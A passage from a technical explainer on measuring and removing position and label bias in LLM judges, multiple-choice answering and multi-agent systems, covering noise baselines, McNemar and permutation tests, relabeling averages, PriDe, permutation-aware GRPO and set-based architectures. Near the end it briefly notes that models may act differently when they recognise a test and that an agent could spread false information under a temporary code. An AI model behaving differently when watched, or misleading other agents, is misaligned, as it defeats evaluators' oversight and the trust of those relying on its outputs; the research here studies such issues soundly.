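Order therefore accounts for roughly 22 pairs, or 11 percent, instead of 18 percent. The evidence that the judge favours the answer shown first is as strong as before, because noise would have split evenly between the two positions. The subtraction is approximate because a strong preference for one position can also change how consistent the judge's repeated verdicts are.

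If the 36 contradictions had split 18 to 18, they would show no lean towards either place, and the tester would need to check whether swapping changes more verdicts than repeating does. McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the pairs where one changed the verdict and the other did not. Suppose 28 verdicts changed only after the swap and 6 only after the repeat. If swapping had no effect of its own, these 34 would divide about evenly, with 17 expected on each side and a standard deviation of 2.9. The count of 28 is 3.8 standard deviations above 17, so order affects the verdicts even though neither place is favoured overall.

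A noise rate of 7 percent is realistic, even at temperature 0. Over ten runs of the same comparisons, Ayyagari found rates from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for the least stable judge. Most verdicts never changed, but those that did were very unstable. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated 200 film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant very positive, and converted the answers back to the original scale. They also ran the original prompt twice. All runs used a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how many ratings changed.

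| Model | Same prompt twice | Numbers reversed | Clearly more than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | Yes |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the clearest evidence of depending on the numbers, although DeepSeek V4 Flash would seem the most dependent without the repeated prompt. The effect exceeded noise in six of the ten models by McNemar's test.

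Recent commercial models also change some of their multiple-choice answers when asked the same question twice, so the effect of reordering the options has to be measured against that rate. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.7 percent of its answers when Ok and colleagues reordered the options and 6.2 percent when they repeated the question unchanged. Of the three models they tested this way, only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed more answers after reordering (21.0 percent, compared with 16.8 percent when the question was repeated).

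Random variation in a model's answers can also hide a dependence on presentation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same ordering problems in different ways to a small Qwen model. Before further training, the model's answers matched 64.8 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated and 57.3 percent of the time when the presentation changed. After one kind of training, the figures were 93.7 and 73.3 percent. Consistency rose on both measures, but the gap attributable to presentation grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

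### What a flip rate misses

The share of cases in which the choice changes is called the flip rate. It ignores changes in probability that are too small to change the top choice. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, introduced the Permutation Bias Metric (PBM) to capture these. For a question with n options, let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to option i, wherever that option appears. Then

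PBM = [Var(p₁) + … + Var(pₙ)] / n,

where each variance is taken over all the possible orders. PBM is 0 if every option keeps the same probability in every order. Here are two invented models choosing between X and Y:

| | Probability of X when first | Probability of X when second | Does the top choice change? | PBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | No | 0.04 |
| Model 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Yes | 0.0001 |

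When Model 1 samples its answers, it chooses X with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.55 in the other. Each probability is 0.2 from their average of 0.75, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Its flip rate is still zero, because X is the more likely answer in both orders. Model 2's more likely answer changes with the order, even though its probabilities barely change.

PBM gives a perfect score of 0 to a useless model that always assigns every option the same probability. Calculating it also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and estimating them from repeated runs adds noise to the variance. Guda and colleagues used at most 24 orders per question and tested only three small models.

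Neither PBM nor the flip rate shows the direction of a bias. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a decision model changed its choice on 8.8 percent of pairs in one political science study and 8.5 percent in another. It favoured the second item in the first study but had almost no preference for either position in the other.

Measuring only the overall lean is no better. Ok and colleagues prove that if every option appears equally often in every place, then

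unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to questions that flip,

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A flip rate of 40 percent with an unevenness of 0.05 gives 0.02, and so does a flip rate of 10 percent with an unevenness of 0.20. A tester should therefore report how often answers change and where they go as separate figures.

### Testing groups of agents

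Agents in a group react to one another, so treating nine agents' votes as nine independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. Del Giudice and colleagues avoided this problem in the voting games with a permutation test, which compares how well the real labels and random shuffles of them fit the votes. Each shuffle keeps the size of every group and reuses the recorded votes, so the agents don't have to run again. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles fit the votes at least as well as the real labels do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

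A single run of a small group can't provide strong evidence. Six agents can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a split that matched the labels perfectly would occur in about one random shuffle in ten. Nine agents can form three groups of three in 280 ways. Combining many runs, as Del Giudice and colleagues did, gives much stronger evidence.

The test shows that agreement correlates with the labels, but not that the labels cause it, because copies of the same model may vote alike whatever labels they see. To test whether the labels are the cause, a researcher has to change the labels the agents see and run the group again, as Del Giudice and colleagues did with false family names.

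Permutation tests also work for lists. *Maya a1* shuffled the recorded positions of the correct option 2,000 times within each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not distort the result. One model changed its answer on 10.7 percent of the questions, but its accuracy had no detectable link to the correct option's position.

### Common mistakes

Running many comparisons produces false alarms, as in the name audits. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* ran 32 tests and corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest of the 32 p-values to be below 0.05/32, the next below 0.05/31, and so on. Claude's lean towards the first place was slight, but it passed this correction easily because the test had so many answers. A report therefore needs to give the size of an effect as well as its significance.

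Comparing several groups can also create a false effect, because the highest and lowest of several random numbers are normally further apart than two random numbers are. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same job, loan and medical cases under names from six demographic groups. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest group scores by the gap between two repeated runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that the expected ratio is about 2.25 even without bias.

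A new label may change more than the tester intended, as when a name chosen to suggest race also suggests social class. Reversing a rating scale defies convention by giving a terrible film a 5, so some of the changes Wang and colleagues found may reflect what the numbers usually mean. A long random ID takes more tokens than a short word, so replacements should be about the same length as the originals.

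Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Presenting the two versions of a case in separate conversations helps, because the model never sees them side by side, but a case with unusually little detail can still look artificial. In a study by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Morla and colleagues, instructions against bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail.

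Finally, a test may be too small to detect an effect. If a model changes none of its answers to 100 questions, its true flip rate could still be 3 percent, since a model with that rate would pass about one such test in 20. If only five verdicts follow position, all five would favor the same position by chance once in 16 tries. Adding a known bias to the data shows whether the test can detect it. Morla and colleagues added a large bias, and their method detected it.

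## How can a system be made to ignore labels?

A company whose AI judge changes its decision when the answers are reordered can shuffle the answers, run every case in both orders, retrain the judge, switch to a model designed to ignore order, or tell the judge to ignore order. An instruction takes almost no effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will comply. A redesigned model can guarantee the same decision in every order, but only people who can change the model's code can use one.

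### Instructions, shuffling and anonymization

Instructions have mostly failed to remove these biases. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for unbiased answers slightly increased its letter bias on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, Zheng and colleagues saw the spread of recall rise from 3.3 to 3.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the spread on MMLU from 5.5 to 4.5 but left it almost unchanged on ARC-Challenge. Shopping agents also kept favouring certain positions after researchers told them not to.

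Shuffling gives every option the same chance of each place, so a preference for first place favours nobody in the long run. But each decision still depends on the order drawn. If a model always recommends the first of two job applicants, shuffling gives each a 50 percent chance, and the better one loses half the time. This matters less when the options are equally good, as in the remedy that filters tools for suitability and then picks one at random. The program also has to draw a new order for every case. If an employer shuffles the applicants once and uses that order for 100 vacancies, the same person has the advantage every time.

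Anonymization means removing or replacing identity labels before the model receives the material. If two applications differ only in the name, and a program replaces both names with "the applicant", the model receives identical text and the name can't affect its decision. This guarantee is exact but covers only the labels that the program removes. When several people or agents appear in one prompt, they need different placeholders, such as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2". These are labels too, so the program should assign them at random or try several assignments.

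Hiding labels can work very well. In debates between copies of Qwen-32B, it almost eliminated the model's tendency to defer to the other copy. But the content can also reveal identity. In the salary experiments, wording that suggested a man raised the estimates even when researchers varied it separately from the name. Removing such clues means rewriting the text, which can also remove relevant facts. For example, deleting "captain of the women's chess team" from a résumé hides both the applicant's sex and an achievement.

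### Averaging over relabelings

A developer can also run every relabeled copy of a case, translate the answers back to the underlying options, and take the mean. Suppose a judge compares summaries X and Y in both orders:

| | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| X second | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A developer who asks only once and takes the more probable answer gets X in one order and Y in the other. Averaging each answer's probability over both orders gives X, whichever order comes first.

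Let f(x) be the probabilities that the model gives to the labels in question x, and let G be the set of all relabelings, with |G| members. The averaged rule is

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx),

where the sum runs over every g in G. The term f(gx) is the model's answer to one relabeled copy, and g⁻¹ translates it back into the original labels.

This rule is exactly equivariant, however biased the model is. To see why, suppose someone applies a relabeling h to the question before the averaging starts. The rule then needs f(ghx) for every g. Write k for the combined relabeling gh, so that g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. As g runs through all the relabelings, k also runs through all of them, and therefore

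F(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ hk⁻¹ f(kx) = h F(x).

In other words, the model answers the same set of copies as before, and only the labels on the final answer change.

Averaging can help a model that has some knowledge but is also biased, though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) trained Google's small Gemma 2B on several multiple-choice tests and had it vote on each question across all possible orders of the answer options. Voting raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 55.2 percent for single answers to 58.9 percent. It made no real difference on PIQA, a test of everyday physics with two options per question.

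Running every order soon takes a lot of compute, so Zheng and colleagues use only the rotations of the list. The average is then exactly equivariant only under rotations, so swapping just the first two options could still change the answer.

Averaging also works best with the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide these, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt, or 400 answers for a question shown in four rotations. Sampling introduces chance errors, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

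### Estimating the lean once

To avoid running every question several times, Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"). It relies on the assumption mentioned earlier that a model's lean towards a letter multiplies its preference for the content. The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5 percent, and run them in every rotation.
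2. For each question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Each content appears once under each letter, so the contents add the same amount to every letter's average. The differences that remain are the model's lean.
3. Average the leans over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the lean towards it, and rescale.

In the example with X and Y, the first summary is always labelled A. The model gave A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and rescaling gives a lean of about 0.65 towards A and 0.35 towards B. Suppose the model then gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on a new question. Dividing these by the lean gives 0.92 and 1.14, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, so the answer changes from A to B.

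With four options and a 5 percent sample, PriDe takes about 1.15 times as many runs as asking every question once, while rotating every question takes four times as many. It works without knowing the correct answers. In the 2023 tests, it mostly changed low-confidence answers and corrected more errors than it introduced. An estimate of the model's lean from one subject usually worked on others, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

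PriDe gives no guarantee for any single question. Ok and colleagues tried a similar correction, and about as many answers changed with the order as before.

Tests on newer models gave mixed results. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied PriDe to Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. The share of answer pairs that received the same verdict in both orders rose from 25.2 to 46.2 percent on MT-Bench but fell from 34.8 to 16.2 percent on JudgeBench. The uncorrected model chose the right answer on JudgeBench only 35 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its answers were probably unreadable. This may explain part of the fall.

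### Training for the same answer in every order

Training can reduce label effects without extra runs when the model is used. One approach is reinforcement learning in which a program scores the model's answers. Other-play applies a related idea to cooperating agents.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge pairs of answers. They compared several versions on pairs where one answer was known to be correct:

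| Judge | Verdict changed with order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 28.7% | 43.9% |

Training the judge on both orders had almost no effect on how often its verdict changed on these pairs. It became clearly more consistent only when the reward depended on both verdicts. Its accuracy in a single order was then 58.4 percent, about the same as the 59.2 percent it reached when trained on both orders without that condition.

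Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of the judge that scored each answer separately. It gave the better answer a higher score in 53.8 percent of pairs and tied the two answers in 9.4 percent. The best pairwise version chose the better answer in both orders in 43.9 percent of pairs. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap was smaller, at 65.0 percent for separate scoring and 61.2 percent for pairwise, and the two approaches did equally well on JudgeBench.

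### Comparing answers across orders

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues adapted GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. Their permutation-aware version treats all the orders of a question as one group:

1. Write a four-option question in five orders, using the four rotations and the reverse of the original. For a pair of answers to judge, use both orders.
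2. Sample eight answers in each order, which makes 40 for a four-option question, and translate the letters into the options they stand for.
3. Give each answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
4. Add +1 if the answer matches the most common choice among the 40, and −1 if it doesn't or if two choices tie for most common. For judging, compare each answer with one from the other order instead.
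5. Subtract the average reward of the whole group and divide by the standard deviation.
6. Make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, without letting the model drift far from its original state.

The program also makes small adjustments for length and format. Ordinary GRPO compares an answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. If a model is right all eight times in one order and wrong all eight times in another, every answer to a given prompt has the same reward, so ordinary GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Comparing answers across orders favours the right ones.

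Because agreement is also rewarded, a correct answer that differs from the most common choice scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer that matches it (−1 + 1 = 0). Training may therefore do little to encourage the occasional right answer on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on three sets of answer pairs:

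| Version | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 25.2% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning | 68.2% | 48.5% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 88.0% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the improvement over the direct answers comes from reasoning and ordinary GRPO training. Comparing across orders and rewarding agreement add 2 to 7 points. On MT-Bench, either change alone raised agreement to 83 or 84 percent. The gain was only one point for the larger Qwen3-32B, whose answers already agreed across orders on 90.6 percent of MT-Bench pairs after ordinary GRPO.

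The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran each question in all 24 orders of its answer choices and took the most common answer. Qwen3-8B was right 43.8 percent of the time after training with ordinary GRPO and 56.7 percent after training with the permutation-aware version.

The trained models still depended on labels. On JudgeBench, the permutation-aware Llama gave consistent verdicts on 79.0 percent of pairs when only the letters changed, but on 45.5 percent when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set of answer pairs, it was consistent on 87.2 percent when the answers swapped places under fixed letters, as in training. That figure fell to between 62 and 67 percent when the researchers changed only the letters or only the order. The model apparently learned to handle the swap used in training better than relabeling in general.

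Training on all 24 orders instead of five raised the score on a short version of MMLU from 75 to 77 percent, but took nearly five times as much computation.

### Models that read options as a set

Developers can also build invariance into a transformer by changing its position codes and causal mask, the two parts that depend on order. The causal mask keeps a token from drawing on later text.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Set-Based Prompting that does this for existing models. In the river question, "Danube" and "Ural" would both start at the same position number. The model would process each name without using the other, then use both to process the text that follows. Swapping the rivers would therefore not change the calculation.

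The options can't have letters or numbers, because those would give them an order again. When the researchers put numbers back, accuracy improved but the guarantee no longer held. Without numbers, the method can reduce accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 2 models did about as well as they did with the options in a typical order, while Llama 3 did as badly as it did with them in its worst order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the model does less computation, can't compare the options as it reads them, and receives input unlike anything in its training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses the unfamiliar input by training models on prompts in this format, which significantly improved their accuracy.

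PINE, a method by Ziqi Wang and colleagues, still lets the model compare each option with all the others. When the model processes an option, it treats that option as the last one and arranges the others by relevance, with the most relevant closest. Relevance depends only on content, so the original order has no effect.

Letting a model compare the options seems to matter a great deal. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, Llama-3-8B chose the better of two answers 65.3 percent of the time when their order was shuffled and 73.4 percent with PINE. A method that blocked attention between the answers and gave them the same positions, much as Set-Based Prompting does, scored 56.5 percent. PINE gained only 1.9 points on RewardBench as a whole, and one model tested, Qwen1.5-72B, lost about a point.

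Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM requires further training. The options all start at the same position number. Each option and the question can draw on each other, but the options can't draw on one another directly. This restriction also keeps the options' words from getting mixed up. Suppose one person says Paris is great and London is awful, and another says the reverse. If all the words shared one set of positions and could draw on one another freely, the model couldn't tell which adjective belonged to which city.

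On ARC-Challenge, an ordinary Gemma 2B trained on the same material as Set-LLM averaged 56.3 percent across all orders of the answer options, but it got only 26.9 percent of the questions right in every order. Set-LLM scored 65.0 percent on both measures with a single run per question. Across five small models and four tests, it beat a vote over many orders in 16 of the 20 model-test pairs. The researchers trained each model separately for each test, so these results don't show how a general chatbot would perform after the same changes.

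| Method | Extra training | Can options draw on each other? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Based Prompting | No | No | Slightly less than usual |
| PINE | No | Yes | About 2 times for two answers, 8 times for 20 documents |
| Set-LLM | Yes | Only through the rest of the prompt | About the same, but needs 32-bit numbers |

Set-LLM needs 32-bit numbers. Its proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their sums, so the results depend slightly on the order of addition. Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies with 32-bit numbers, but these take more computing power than the shorter numbers models normally use.

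### Agents without lasting identities

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from lists of options to groups of agents. All the agents share one trained model. Each agent sees its own information, recent messages from its neighbours, and a code for each connection, but not names, roles or the size of the group. The codes are random and last for one task.

During training, the researchers reordered each agent's neighbours, renamed the codes, and taught the model to make the same decision with the codes changed to match. They also proved that relabeling the agents leaves the group's behaviour unchanged, apart from the labels, under these conditions:

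- The starting situation and any random draws get the same relabeling as the agents.
- What each agent sees changes only in its labels.
- The model's decision changes in the same way.
- The software that delivers messages and carries out decisions treats the relabeled decisions in the same way.

The proof shows that if two runs match at one moment, the agents see matching situations and make matching decisions, so the runs also match at the next moment.

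The trained model meets the condition on decisions only approximately, so the proposition describes an ideal that the system approaches. After relabeling, the model's decision matched exactly in 91 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent without the special training. If mismatches were independent, 64 agents making one decision each would all match only about once in 400 tries.

In a task where 64 agents had to combine scattered pieces of information, Waggle succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, and the best of the other methods succeeded 43.7 percent of the time. The methods differed in many ways, so we can't attribute this gain to anonymity. A closer comparison added only the training on relabeled situations and tested whether groups could revise a decision after new evidence contradicted it. The success rate was 80 percent without this training and 82 percent with it, a difference well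 within the variation between training runs.

### When the label is needed

Some lists have a meaningful order, such as the steps of a recipe or the events in a medical history, so someone has to tell the system which parts of the prompt it may reorder.

Names can also carry useful information, as category names such as "positive" do. A developer can sometimes replace a name with the information that makes it useful. For example, a developer could give an orchestrator an agent's record of answering 90 of its last 100 questions correctly, without including which company made the agent.

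People may also need to know which agent acted. If an agent spreads false information under a temporary code, the others can't recognise that agent in the next task. The software can keep a record of which agent had which code without showing it to the models. Zou and colleagues recommend verifying where evidence came from when agents' actions have serious consequences, and warn that temporary codes don't guarantee privacy.

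Even a perfectly equivariant system needs a label or a random draw to break an exact tie, such as when identical agents must split two tasks. In Waggle, temporary priorities for each task helped mainly in networks that were too symmetric for the agents to single out a leader.

Tie-breaking can easily reintroduce position bias, because many standard functions for finding the highest score return the first of several equal scores. Egressy and Stühmer instead break ties in their votes at random. If the software also records the random choice, an auditor can reproduce the decision.
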